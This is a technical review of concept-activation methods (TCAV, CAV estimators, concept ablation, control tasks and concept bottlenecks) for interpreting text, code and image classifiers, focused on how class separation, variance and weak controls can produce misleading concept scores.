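More recent work intervenes on activations instead of words. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tests necessity in vision-language models by replacing a concept's component, and tests sufficiency by restoring it. Definitions of these terms still vary between papers. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026), necessity means that a concept absent from the input has no effect on the output.

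### Is negative emotion sufficient for abuse?

Negative emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for abuse. A stereotype can be abusive without any negative words, and a complaint about discrimination can contain many without being abusive. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether three classifiers had nevertheless learned that negative emotion is sufficient. They named the classifiers Jigsaw, TweetEval and Civil Comments, after their training data or benchmark. The Civil Comments classifier is the one from the sentiment study.

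Their reference test used a challenge set in which every sentence contains the concept but only half are abusive. For emotions directed at protected groups, they took 280 sentences from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors. Half describe a group as "disgusting" or something similar, and half are objections to such language, as in "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." A classifier that treats the concept as sufficient for abuse would flag both kinds.

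The metric, False_Suff, is 1 minus the area under the curve of accuracy against the decision threshold. It has a simpler form. A classifier that gives a text the probability $p$ of being abusive flags it at every threshold below $p$, which is a share $p$ of all thresholds. For a balanced challenge set, it follows that

$$\text{False\_Suff} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (\bar p_{\text{abusive}} - \bar p_{\text{non-abusive}})\big]$$

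where the two $\bar p$ are the mean probabilities for the two halves. The value is 0 for perfect separation and 0.5 if both halves have the same mean. A classifier that never flags anything would also get 0.5, so the metric shows false sufficiency only together with high probabilities. That condition holds here, because all three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds at a wide range of thresholds.

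The values were 0.40 for Jigsaw, 0.41 for Civil Comments and 0.50 for TweetEval. Jigsaw's mean probability was only 0.20 higher for the hateful sentences than for the objections, and TweetEval's did not differ between them.

Nejadgholi and colleagues then asked whether TCAV could give the same answer without a challenge set. They returned to linear classifiers, each trained on 50 concept sentences and 200 random tweets, and added a score for magnitude:

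$$\text{TCAV}_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X,\; S_{C,k}(x) > 0} S_{C,k}(x)$$

Here $X$ is a set of 2,000 random tweets. For negative emotion about protected groups, Jigsaw and TweetEval both had an ordinary TCAV score of 1, so this score could not distinguish them. The magnitude was 0.15 for TweetEval, 0.05 for Civil Comments and 0.04 for Jigsaw, the same ranking as in the challenge set.

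### Where the two measures disagree

A second experiment used the template "They are ___", filled in with words for four emotions, and a new challenge set about groups such as doctors and teachers. The agreement was weaker than in the first experiment.

| Classifier | Measure | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | False_Suff | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
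| Civil Comments | Magnitude | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | False_Suff | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Jigsaw | Magnitude | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | False_Suff | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| TweetEval | Magnitude | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

TweetEval ranks first on both magnitude and false sufficiency for every emotion, and Nejadgholi and colleagues consider the two sets of results consistent. But the order of the other two classifiers, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, reverses between the two measures for all four emotions. Disgust has the highest magnitude of the four emotions in every classifier but the lowest false sufficiency in Civil Comments and Jigsaw.

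Magnitudes are also hard to compare between networks because they depend on the scale of each network's activations and logits. The researchers advise using their scores only to compare classifiers, and differences in scale matter most in those comparisons.

The Civil Comments results also conflict with the earlier study. The group had concluded from averaged CAVs that this classifier had learned negative sentiment as a coherent feature. When the group used linear classifiers and emotion words, the TCAV scores ranged from 0.19 for fear to 0.48 for disgust, none significant, and it concluded that the classifier had not fully learned negative emotion as a coherent feature. The two studies used different word lists as well as different CAVs. Scores for disgust had a standard deviation of 0.37, so they varied widely between runs, much as in the group's first attempt with linear classifiers. Whether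 a concept counts as "coherent" may therefore depend on how the analyst computes the CAV.

The challenge sets also differ in difficulty. In the HateCheck sentences, the same word can appear in an insult and in an objection to it, so the classifier has to use context. In the new set, the abusive sentences contain words such as "pathetic", while the others contain words such as "crushed". A classifier could separate the two groups by vocabulary alone, which may be why Jigsaw did much better on this set.

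### Two readings of the scores

Nejadgholi and colleagues interpret the results to mean that all three classifiers associate emotion with abuse to some degree, and that TweetEval relies on emotion so heavily that it neglects the context. Other evidence makes this plausible. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) reports that popular industrial and academic detectors often confuse hatefulness with the polarity of emotions, so they may flag posts that express anger about hate.

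As with PHP declarations and random code, class separation could also produce these scores, because a classifier rates "They are disgusting" as more abusive than a random tweet. This confound depends on how the classifier scores the sentence, not on the sentence's correct label. It therefore remains even if, as the group argues in the sentiment study, a template such as "They are terrible" has no correct label without context, since "they" could be computers. The classifier gave "I saw these people. They are terrible." a toxicity probability of 0.56, compared with 0.01 for the first sentence alone.

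### Correlated and constitutive concepts

Part of the difficulty is that "negative emotion" covers two kinds of words. Words like "infuriated" describe how someone feels. They are correlated with abuse, but texts that contain them may not be abusive. Words like "pathetic", said of a person, are insults, and insulting people is part of what abuse means.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a related distinction between irrelevant features and necessary ones. A good sentiment model should ignore the punctuation in a review, but even an ideal model has to use negation words, whose effect depends on context. Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the label. Balkır and colleagues point out that hate speech by definition targets a protected group, whereas general abuse need not. A mention of such a group is therefore part of what defines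 hate speech but is only correlated with abuse.

Analysts can test a concept that correlates with the class by choosing examples that break the correlation. Some non-abusive sentences express negative emotion, such as "<group> were infuriated by the injustice", and some abusive sentences do not, such as "You are so smart for a woman". Contrasting non-abusive emotional sentences with non-abusive neutral ones gives a CAV whose class term is zero. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly recommends that the linear classifier usually be trained on examples from a single class to isolate a confounding concept. The 2023 challenge set contains 40 non-abusive sentences for each emotion, but Nejadgholi and colleagues used them only to test the classifiers' outputs, not to build CAVs.

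An analyst cannot collect a similar contrast set for insults, because an insult that isn't abusive would be a borderline case at best. Editing the insult out of a text doesn't help either, because that may change the correct label. If it does, the abuse logit should fall, so a fall cannot show whether the classifier responded to "insult" or to "abuse", a question that assumes the two can be separated.

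If the class is broad, the analyst can still contrast insults with threats, but this shows only which of the two the classifier treats as stronger evidence. The contrast is unavailable when the label is "insult" itself. *E-TCAV* (2026) also uses "insult" and "obscene" as concepts on a toxicity dataset, where any competent classifier should produce a high concept score.

The disgust results fit this distinction. Many disgust words are insults when applied to people, so a classifier that recognises insults should have a high magnitude for disgust and still separate abusive sentences from the others. Jigsaw did both, with a higher magnitude for disgust than for any other emotion and the lowest false sufficiency in the experiment, 0.08. Reading that magnitude as over-reliance would count recognising insults as a fault.

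For a constitutive concept, a low score is more informative than a high one. Implicit abuse is abuse by definition, so the zeros in the first study suggested that the classifiers failed to recognise it, and the classifiers' errors confirmed this. An analyst can also separate an insult into its usual signs, such as profanity or a harsh adjective, and break each sign's correlation with abuse by using it in harmless text. HateCheck does this with "disgusting", and TweetEval failed the test.

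## What repeated runs and significance tests can and cannot show

Marmello's scores for "comment" could differ by half the scale between runs, and Nejadgholi and colleagues could not reproduce their first TCAV results on text. Several papers have since explained what causes this instability and how to reduce it. Stable scores are more useful, but they can still be wrong in the same way on every run.

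For a difference-of-means CAV, noise and bias have separate formulas. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat both sets of examples as random draws and derive the CAV's average and its spread:

$$\mathbb{E}[v_C] = \mu_C - \mu_N \qquad \text{Cov}(v_C) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}$$

Here $\mu_C$ and $\mu_N$ are the mean activations of the two populations the examples come from, and $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_N$ describe how much activations vary within each. The spread of the CAVs is noise that shrinks as the example sets grow, but their average does not depend on the size of the sets. If one population is all PHP and the other is mixed code, the average CAV contains the class direction however many examples the analyst collects.

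Repeated runs usually redraw the negatives but keep the same concept set, so the spread between runs leaves out the noise from sampling the concept examples. With 30 concept examples, 500 negatives and equal variation in both populations, the variance from sampling concept examples, $\Sigma_C/n_C$, is about 17 times the variance from sampling negatives.

### How scores vary with the number of random examples

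Wenkmann and Garreau study the variation that repeated runs can show. They keep the concept set fixed, let the number of random examples $N$ grow, and prove that the variance of a logistic-regression CAV falls as $1/N$ under mild assumptions, so ten times as many random examples should cut the variance to a tenth. They prove the same rate for support vector machines and the difference of means. The variance of concept sensitivities also falls at this rate because each sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV.

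The TCAV score may not become more stable as the number of random examples, $N$, grows, because it counts the signs of sensitivities. Suppose an input's sensitivity has a true value of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ across runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the measured sensitivity is positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.02, this probability is 58% for 100 random examples and 98% for 10,000. When $\mu$ is exactly zero, it is 50% for any $N$. The variation from such borderline inputs does not average out, because they all share one CAV and their signs can flip together.

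In their text experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau used a BERT sentiment classifier for IMDb film reviews. The concepts were hand-picked sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For each $N$ from 10 to 300, they computed 50 CAVs with different random examples and repeated this ten times. They fitted curves to the variance of the scores, and the table gives the corresponding standard deviations.

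| CAV estimator | Layer | 10 random examples | 300 random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Logistic regression | 4 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Linear support vector machine | 2 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Linear support vector machine | 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Difference of means | 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Difference of means | 4 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Using thirty times as many random examples reduces the standard deviation only from 0.24 to 0.15 for logistic regression in layer 4. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute such plateaus largely to borderline inputs, but their own fits suggest that the lack of a stable CAV direction also contributes. The variance of the logistic-regression CAVs fell by a factor of only 4 to 5 over this range, instead of the 30 that a pure $1/N$ law predicts. The variance of the difference-of-means CAVs did fall by a factor of about 30, and their scores show almost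 no plateau.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as possible to get a stable CAV. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of random examples each, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. If the standard deviation of a single run is 0.15, the standard deviation of the average over 30 runs is about 0.03.

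Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the size of the concept set. They found that larger sets made the CAVs more stable, but warn that a large set can still represent the intended concept poorly. For example, if every function declaration in a set is written in PHP, increasing the set from three hundred examples to three thousand doesn't separate the concept from the language.

### Replacing the count with a smooth score

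Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, change the score instead of the number of runs. For each input $x_i$ of the class, they estimate $\tau_i$, the standard deviation its sensitivity would have if one recomputed the CAV from new examples. Their score for $m$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_{C,k}(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how steeply each input's contribution rises from 0 to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, an input whose sensitivity is half a standard deviation above zero contributes 0.69, and one at three standard deviations contributes 0.999. Ordinary TCAV would count both as 1, and a very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary score back.

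Two settings for $\kappa$ follow from assuming that the noise is normally distributed. With $\kappa = 1$, each contribution is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, given no prior expectation about its sign. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ runs but needs only one CAV. Its variance is never larger than that of the average, and for a single input it is roughly a third smaller.

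This contradicts the advice to split a fixed supply of random examples over several runs. Suppose an input's sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when all the examples go into one CAV. The sensitivity is then positive 98% of the time. If the analyst divides the examples among five CAVs, each is noisier by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, and the sensitivity is positive only 81% of the time. The expected score moves towards 0.5 although the network is the same. Wenkmann and Garreau compared variances, which would not show this shift. Random examples of text and code are usually so easy to obtain that an analyst can avoid this problem by drawing a large new set for every run.

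For an input with a true sensitivity of zero, the smooth score with $\kappa = 1$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Because $\tau_i$ shrinks as the sets grow, even a tiny sensitivity eventually counts in full, so a score near 1 means that the sign is certain, but the effect may still be small. The experiments used bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten classes and three separately trained networks.

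### When zero variance is the expected result

*E-TCAV* attributes the instability mainly to the linear classifier that produces the CAV. A support vector machine's direction depends on the examples closest to the boundary, so a few unusual negatives can change that direction. The paper recommends the pattern-CAV, which it calls SignalCAV. Here the pattern-CAV equals the difference of means, so it uses every example.

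The paper also scores agreement between layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between a layer's TCAV scores and those of the penultimate layer, the last before the final linear step. In the last few layers of image networks, SignalCAV usually gave higher agreement than the support vector machine, and the paper proposes computing scores only at the penultimate layer to save time. On ImageNet, the support vector machine mostly gave higher agreement, and the paper recommends it there.

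The text experiment used a RoBERTa model that classifies Wikipedia comments as toxic or non-toxic. The concepts "insult" and "obscene" came from the dataset's labels, and ChatGPT generated the examples for a third concept, "neutral". The experiment used random tweets as negatives and 30 CAVs per concept.

| Measure | SignalCAV | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of layers 7 to 11 with the penultimate layer | 1.000 in every layer | 0.44 to 0.70 |
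| Average standard deviation of scores | 0.000 | 0.162 |
| Average p-value | 0.000 | 0.032 |

These apparently perfect results imply that, up to rounding, every concept scored 0 or 1 in every layer and every run. At the penultimate layer, a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. A standard deviation of zero means that all runs gave the same score, and perfect agreement means that the five earlier layers gave it too.

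Class separation alone would produce this pattern, because a SignalCAV score at the penultimate layer only shows which set has the higher average logit. A working toxicity classifier gives insulting comments a higher average toxicity logit than random tweets, by a gap too wide for the choice of tweets to reverse. A random selection of toxic comments should therefore also score 1 with no variance. "Neutral" would score 0 if its texts merely had a lower average toxicity logit than the random tweets. When scores at earlier layers agree with the penultimate layer's score, they only match this comparison of average logits.

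An image experiment in the same paper shows that a steadier estimator can change the conclusion. The networks distinguished blond from non-blond hair, and the concept was "necktie". For the non-blond class, the support vector machine gave insignificant scores of 0.52 and 0.45 in two late layers of one network, DenseNet-121. SignalCAV gave 1.000 in both layers, again with no variance.

*E-TCAV* takes the high necktie scores as a sign that both estimators found the right direction. About 99.35% of blond people in the dataset wear no necktie, so a network could have learned to use neckties as a shortcut. But if neckties are more common among non-blond people, the necktie set contains a smaller share of blond people than the set without neckties. A network that used only hair color would then give the necktie set a higher average non-blond logit, and SignalCAV would score 1 at the penultimate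 layer. The support vector machine's unstable scores left open whether the network used neckties.

### Disagreement between layers and overlap between concepts

Nicolson and colleagues explain why results can differ between layers even when the CAVs are good. They call two CAVs consistent if adding the first to an earlier layer's activations has the same effect as adding the second to a later layer's. They prove that this can hold for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the CAV. Neural networks are unlikely to meet this condition, so CAVs from different layers generally test different versions of a concept.

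In one set of synthetic images of shapes, the concept "cross" influenced "solid red squares" positively in one layer and negatively in the next. Linear classifiers could decode shape concepts in each of these layers with over 93% accuracy. In a network trained on ImageNet, stripes raised the logits of tigers and leopards in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones.

To measure how common such conflicts are, they compare the concept's score in each layer with the average score of random CAVs. If $q$ is the share of layers in which the concept's score is higher, their consistency score is $|2q - 1|$. This gives 0.5 if the concept scores higher in three of four layers, and 0 if the layers split evenly. The average consistency score was 0.84 for the synthetic images and 0.87 for ImageNet. Complete disagreement was rare (5.5% and 2.1% of cases), but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5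 or less.

An analyst who tests one layer can therefore get a result that the next layer reverses, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several. Agreement across layers is limited evidence, however, because the class direction is present in every layer that separates the classes, so a confounded score can easily be consistent too. In Nicolson and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment, the scores for many medical concepts were consistent across layers with both kinds of negatives, yet they concluded that neither kind gave meaningful scores. Marmello's "PHP function declaration" also scored close to 1 in every layer.

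Their check for entanglement is more relevant to class separation. A CAV is entangled when it represents other concepts besides the one it is named after. They compute the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs and look for values that contradict what the concepts mean. In the synthetic data, the CAVs for red and triangle became more similar as the two concepts occurred together more often in the training images. When they always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. Colours that exclude each other had negative similarities, so a CAV for red also partly meant "not blue".

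For a text or code classifier, an analyst could add a CAV for the class itself to this comparison, made from random members of the class and the same negatives. In the constructed PHP example, this class CAV has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the function declaration CAV. Such a high value is a warning sign that the declaration score may reflect class separation. It doesn't show that the classifier ignores declarations, because the small part of the declaration CAV that differs from the class CAV may also affect the logit.

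Nicolson and colleagues also recommend checking whether an image CAV depends on where the concept appears in the picture. Text CAVs made from joined token vectors need a similar check for the concept's position in the text.

### A steadier estimate of the wrong direction

In the constructed example, more data makes a spurious effect far more significant. The classifier recognises PHP and ignores function declarations, so the sensitivity is the CAV's first coordinate. With $N$ random snippets as negatives, this coordinate has a mean of 5/3 and a standard deviation of about $0.75/\sqrt{N}$. The mean is therefore 7 standard deviations above zero with 10 random snippets and 39 with 300.

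The other improvements do not help either. Averaging over runs gives a more precise estimate of the same score. α-TCAV gives a value of practically 1, because moving along this direction almost certainly raises the PHP logit. The difference of means, the most stable estimator in the experiments above, keeps the whole class direction. A less stable estimator would sometimes fail the significance test and so hide the error, as the support vector machine may have done with neckties.

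The choice of negatives can bias scores even more directly. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) showed on an image classifier that someone who controls the negatives can push the scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1. They present this as a worst case and manipulated activations in a hidden layer, so the result does not show how easily a selection of ordinary inputs could do the same. Rerunning the analysis with more examples from the same manipulated source would only reproduce the biased scores. An analyst can guard against both deliberate and accidental bias by reporting where the negatives came from and repeating the analysis with negatives from a different source.

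Another way to repeat the test is to retrain the network with a different random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Networks with different seeds can represent the same concept differently. CAV runs all use one trained network, so they cannot show whether a score is typical of the training data or peculiar to that network. Retraining can, and it takes little compute when only a small classification layer needs training. But every retrained network that classifies PHP correctly will again separate PHP from the other languages, so a confounded score should persist after retraining too.

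### Which null hypothesis addresses class separation

A significance test can only rule out its own null hypothesis. The table lists each procedure's reference and whether a placebo made of random PHP snippets would pass when the negatives are random code.

| Procedure | Null hypothesis or reference | Would the placebo pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Original t-test | The average score is 0.5 | Yes |
| Comparison with random CAVs (LIT, Nicolson and colleagues) | The concept scores the same as random examples | Yes |
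| Permutation test | The labels "concept" and "negative" are interchangeable | Yes |
| α-TCAV with $\kappa = 1$ | Not a test; gives the probability that the sensitivity is above zero | Yes, with a value near 1 |
| Comparison with placebos | The concept has no more effect than random examples of its class | Only by chance |
| Comparison within a class | Among inputs of one class, the concept label is unrelated to the activations' effect on the logit | Only by chance |

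*E-TCAV* uses a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level but does not state the null hypothesis. The test would not show whether its toxicity scores reflect class separation, whether it compares them with 0.5 or with scores from random CAVs.

Only the last two null hypotheses in the table address whether a score measures the concept or class separation. For the comparison with placebos, the analyst draws many random sets from the concept's class, each as large as the concept set, and contrasts them with the same negatives used for the concept. The concept's sensitivities then have to be larger than those of nearly all the placebos. The comparison has to use the size of the sensitivities because the TCAV scores may all be 1.

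For the comparison within a class, the analyst draws both the concept set and the negative set from that class, then shuffles the labels "concept" and "negative" among the examples to see what scores arise by chance. Each shuffle uses a different selection of concept examples, so this test also accounts for noise from that selection, which ordinary repeated runs do not reveal.

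## Removing discovered concepts and replacing concepts with random ones

Placebo and within-class comparisons need a set of examples for a named concept. Methods that discover concepts without labels don't start with one, so researchers usually evaluate them by ablating a discovered concept and measuring the drop in accuracy. A large drop shows that the classifier depends on the removed direction, but not what the direction means. Removing a class direction, which has no meaning beyond the class, should lower accuracy as much as removing any other direction.

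### Removing a sentence's own concept

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that assigns a language model's activations to 400 vectors, called codes. An encoder slightly adjusts each word's activation in a lower layer, and the method replaces the result with a nearby code. A second network is trained to reconstruct a higher layer's activations from the codes and some information from the lower layer's activations. Each code represents a group of words in context, which Garg and colleagues treat as a concept.

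Their ablation has four steps:

1. Find the word that contributed most to the model's prediction, using a gradient-based attribution method.
2. Look up that word's code, $z$.
3. Remove the code's direction from the vector $x$ that represents the whole sentence, which gives $x - \frac{x \cdot z}{\|z\|^2}\,z$.
4. Give the altered vector to a probe trained on unaltered sentence vectors, and measure the probe's accuracy.

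The experiment has two controls. One removes a random direction, and the other removes codes that are used elsewhere in the dataset but do not belong to the chosen word. The table gives the probe's accuracy on film reviews (positive or negative), Jigsaw comments (toxic or not) and AG News articles (four topics).

| Model and dataset | Nothing removed | Random direction | Another active code | The sentence's own code |
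|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| BERT, AG News | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, Jigsaw | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
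| Qwen, AG News | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

In eight of the nine rows, removing the sentence's own code does the most damage. Garg and colleagues conclude that the damage is specific to the identified concept.

The random direction is a weak control because RoBERTa's sentence vectors have 768 dimensions, so a random direction accounts for only 1/768 of a vector's squared length on average. The codes resemble one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 for RoBERTa on film reviews and 0.91 on AG News, so removing any code also removes much of what the activations have in common. This may be why removing another sentence's code reduced accuracy on AG News from 0.73 to 0.29.

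The accuracies also measure the probe's performance, not the language model's. For RoBERTa, Garg and colleagues alter the sentence vector in layer 8 and pass it directly to the probe, so the model's last four layers never process it. The experiment shows that the probe needs the direction, but it does not test whether RoBERTa's own prediction would change in the same way.

### What accuracy below chance suggests

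The probe's accuracy after the ablation is 0.06. If the ablation had only erased the sentiment, accuracy would be about 0.5, because the two classes are roughly equal in size. The probe's input must therefore still contain information about the sentiment, but with the sign reversed.

A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose sentence vectors have two coordinates, one that is the same for all reviews and one that depends on the class. Positive reviews are at (4, 1), negative reviews are at (4, −1), and the probe classifies them by the sign of the second coordinate. Removing the fixed class direction (0, 1) from every review leaves them all at (4, 0), so the probe can no longer distinguish the classes.

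Now suppose that words in positive reviews have the code (2, 1) and words in negative reviews have the code (2, −1). Removing its own code from a positive review leaves (0.4, −0.8), and removing its own code from a negative review leaves (0.4, 0.8). The probe now gets every review wrong. For a sentence at $(A, a)$ and a code at $(B, b)$, the class coordinate after the removal is

$$\frac{B\,(aB - bA)}{B^2 + b^2}$$

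With all four numbers positive, the sign reverses when $b/B$ is larger than $a/A$, meaning that the code leans towards the class more strongly than the sentence vector does, relative to what they share. This condition does not depend on the code's meaning. A code for praise of the acting and a code for positive reviews in general would both reverse the sign.

Accuracy far below chance therefore suggests that the removed codes differ by class and carry much of the class direction, though Garg and colleagues do not test this inference. It applies to RoBERTa on film reviews and on AG News, where chance is 0.25 and accuracy fell to 0.10. In the other rows, accuracy stayed above chance, which neither supports nor excludes a class direction.

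The same example casts doubt on the control with other active codes. Removing the code (2, −1) from a positive review leaves (1.2, 2.4), which the probe still classifies correctly. Garg and colleagues preferred control codes far from the sentence's own code, which would favour codes from the opposite class. This could explain the gap between 0.62 and 0.06. A stricter control would remove a different code that is just as concentrated in the sentence's own class.

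### Do the codes mean anything besides the class?

Garg and colleagues measured how closely the codes follow the class labels. For RoBERTa on film reviews, an average of 69% of the words assigned to a code came from the code's most common class, compared with 50% for random assignment. Of the words they compared between positive and negative reviews, 76% had a different dominant code in each. For example, "entertainment" received one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Of the words with the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and 97% of those with the second came from positive reviews.

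They interpret this as evidence that the codes capture concepts in context instead of surface words. That is reasonable for "entertainment", which a reviewer can use in praise or complaint. But "simply", which expresses no sentiment itself, behaved the same way. It had a 93% negative code in "quite simply terrible" and a 94% positive code in "simply an eminently enjoyable entertainment". More likely, attention had already spread the sentence's sentiment to all its words by layer 8, and the codes reflected that.

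The human study by Garg and colleagues also cannot distinguish concepts with a specific meaning from concepts that only indicate the class. They showed 14 people word clouds for 19 review sentences, without the sentences, and asked them to guess the model's prediction. The guesses were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from an older clustering method. However, people could guess "positive" from a cloud of assorted positive words. Garg and colleagues also asked language models to rate how well each concept supported the predicted label, and these ratings have the same limitation.

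Other results suggest that sets of codes can differ in how meaningful they are even when removing them damages accuracy equally. Garg and colleagues initialized the codes in three ways, using random activations, standard clusters, and clusters based on the angle between activations. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy after ablation was 0.06 in all three cases. Across models and datasets, however, the language-model judges preferred the angle-based codes in 62.5% of pairwise comparisons and the randomly initialized ones in 25%.

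### Removing concepts that the prediction must pass through

A model can be built so that its prediction depends on the concepts, which removes the need for a separate probe. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach small modules to several layers of a language model. Each module turns the layer's activations into a short list of concept values, and the final classification layer receives only these values. Nobody labels the concepts in advance. After training, language models propose names for them based on the phrases that activate them most strongly.

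For each input, Ranjbar and colleagues rank the concept values by how much they support the correct label, set the top ten to zero and measure how far the label's predicted probability falls. They compare this drop with the drop from removing ten random values. The table shows the results on GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotion labels. The controls have the same kind of modules but are trained without the terms that encourage selective and distinct concepts.

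| Model | Fall after removing the top ten | Fall after removing ten random values |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers, with concept terms | 0.283 | 0.001 |
| Several layers, control | 0.371 | 0.003 |
| Last layer only, with concept terms | 0.402 | 0.007 |
| Last layer only, control | 0.488 | 0.008 |

Ranjbar and colleagues say that a large gap shows that a model relies on the removed values but does not prove that those values are clean semantic concepts. Both of their controls support this caution because they had larger gaps than the corresponding concept models.

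Ranking values by support nearly guarantees a gap. A value's support is its direct contribution to the label's logit, so removing the top ten lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their supports if the layer weights stay fixed. The weights can change after the removal, but the test still mostly measures how concentrated the evidence is. On AG News, the multi-layer control's evidence was spread thinly, and its gap was only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for the concept model.

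HI-Concept, an earlier method that directly rewards concepts' impact on predictions, had the largest gap on AG News, at 0.83. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* because discovered concepts may only correlate with a prediction. For example, "hot" often occurs in "hot mess", so a concept method might explain a negative review by a "weather" concept, even though removing that concept doesn't change the prediction.

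HI-Concept learns a small set of concept directions from which a second network reconstructs the model's activations. During training, it removes concepts and rewards the directions whose removal changes the output most. For Llama-7B on AG News, removing one concept changed the reconstruction's accuracy by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for ConceptSHAP, the method HI-Concept builds on. The comparison is uneven because predictions from ConceptSHAP's reconstruction agreed with Llama's only 17% of the time, compared with 82% for HI-Concept, so ConceptSHAP's reconstruction had little accuracy to lose.

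This training objective addresses the "weather" problem because it doesn't reward directions that have no effect on the output. It also favours class directions, because few changes affect a classifier's output more than a move from one class towards another. In the AG News comparison by Ranjbar and colleagues, HI-Concept's concepts had a label purity of 0.43, where 0.25 is chance. That is too low for each concept to match a single topic, but a direction that separates two equally common topics from the other two would have a purity of only 0.5.

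### Control tasks in language research

Ablation tests a concept by removing it, while another type of test compares the concept with a meaningless substitute. Hewitt and Liang introduced this idea to research on language-model probes in 2019, calling it "control tasks."

A probe may predict words' parts of speech from their activations with high accuracy because the activations represent parts of speech, or because the probe is flexible enough to memorise each word's usual label. To separate these explanations, Hewitt and Liang built a control task in which every distinct word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The labels had no linguistic meaning, so a probe could learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Probes with similar accuracy on the real task could differ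 widely in selectivity.

An ordinary control task, like the permutation test, can't detect class separation because its random labels are unrelated to the class. The control labels have to preserve the relation to the class, as a placebo does. Suppose the control's positives are random PHP snippets and its negatives are an equally large sample of mixed code, 28% of it PHP. A probe that recognises only PHP would classify all the positives and 72% of the negatives correctly, for an overall accuracy of 86%. If the probe for function declarations reaches 90%, its selectivity is 4 points against this control, compared with 40 against a control at chance (50%).

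### Random names in a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model predicts the values of named concepts, then predicts the class from those values alone, which makes its explanations seem trustworthy. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced all the concept names with random text to test how much the names matter.

De Santis and colleagues used VLG-CBM, a published method in which a language model proposes concepts for each class and an object detector marks them in the training images. The detector looks for a concept only in images of the class it was proposed for. Using a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, they replaced every concept name with "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza", and otherwise ran the published code unchanged.

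The model with random names was about as accurate as the original image network (76.7%) and needed only one or two concepts per prediction. De Santis and colleagues explain that a concept marked as present only in images of one species is almost the same as the species label. The network learns to recognise the species, and its output is labelled "bird pizza".

The number of contributing concepts (NCC) measures how many concepts are behind a prediction. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its activation times its weight for the class. NCC is the smallest number of concepts that account for 95% of all contributions, averaged over images and classes. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the largest two make up 90% of the total and the largest three make up 96%, so the count is 3. The bird model with random names reached its high accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5.

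The remedy is to look for every concept in every image, regardless of class. Accuracy then fell substantially with both random and real names. With real names it was 69.1% at an NCC of 5, and real names did slightly better than random ones when the model could use only a few concepts. De Santis and colleagues' own method, which takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder and annotates images from all classes, reached 73.7% at the same NCC and clearly outperformed its version with random names. The advantage of real names largely disappeared at an NCC of 10 or more.

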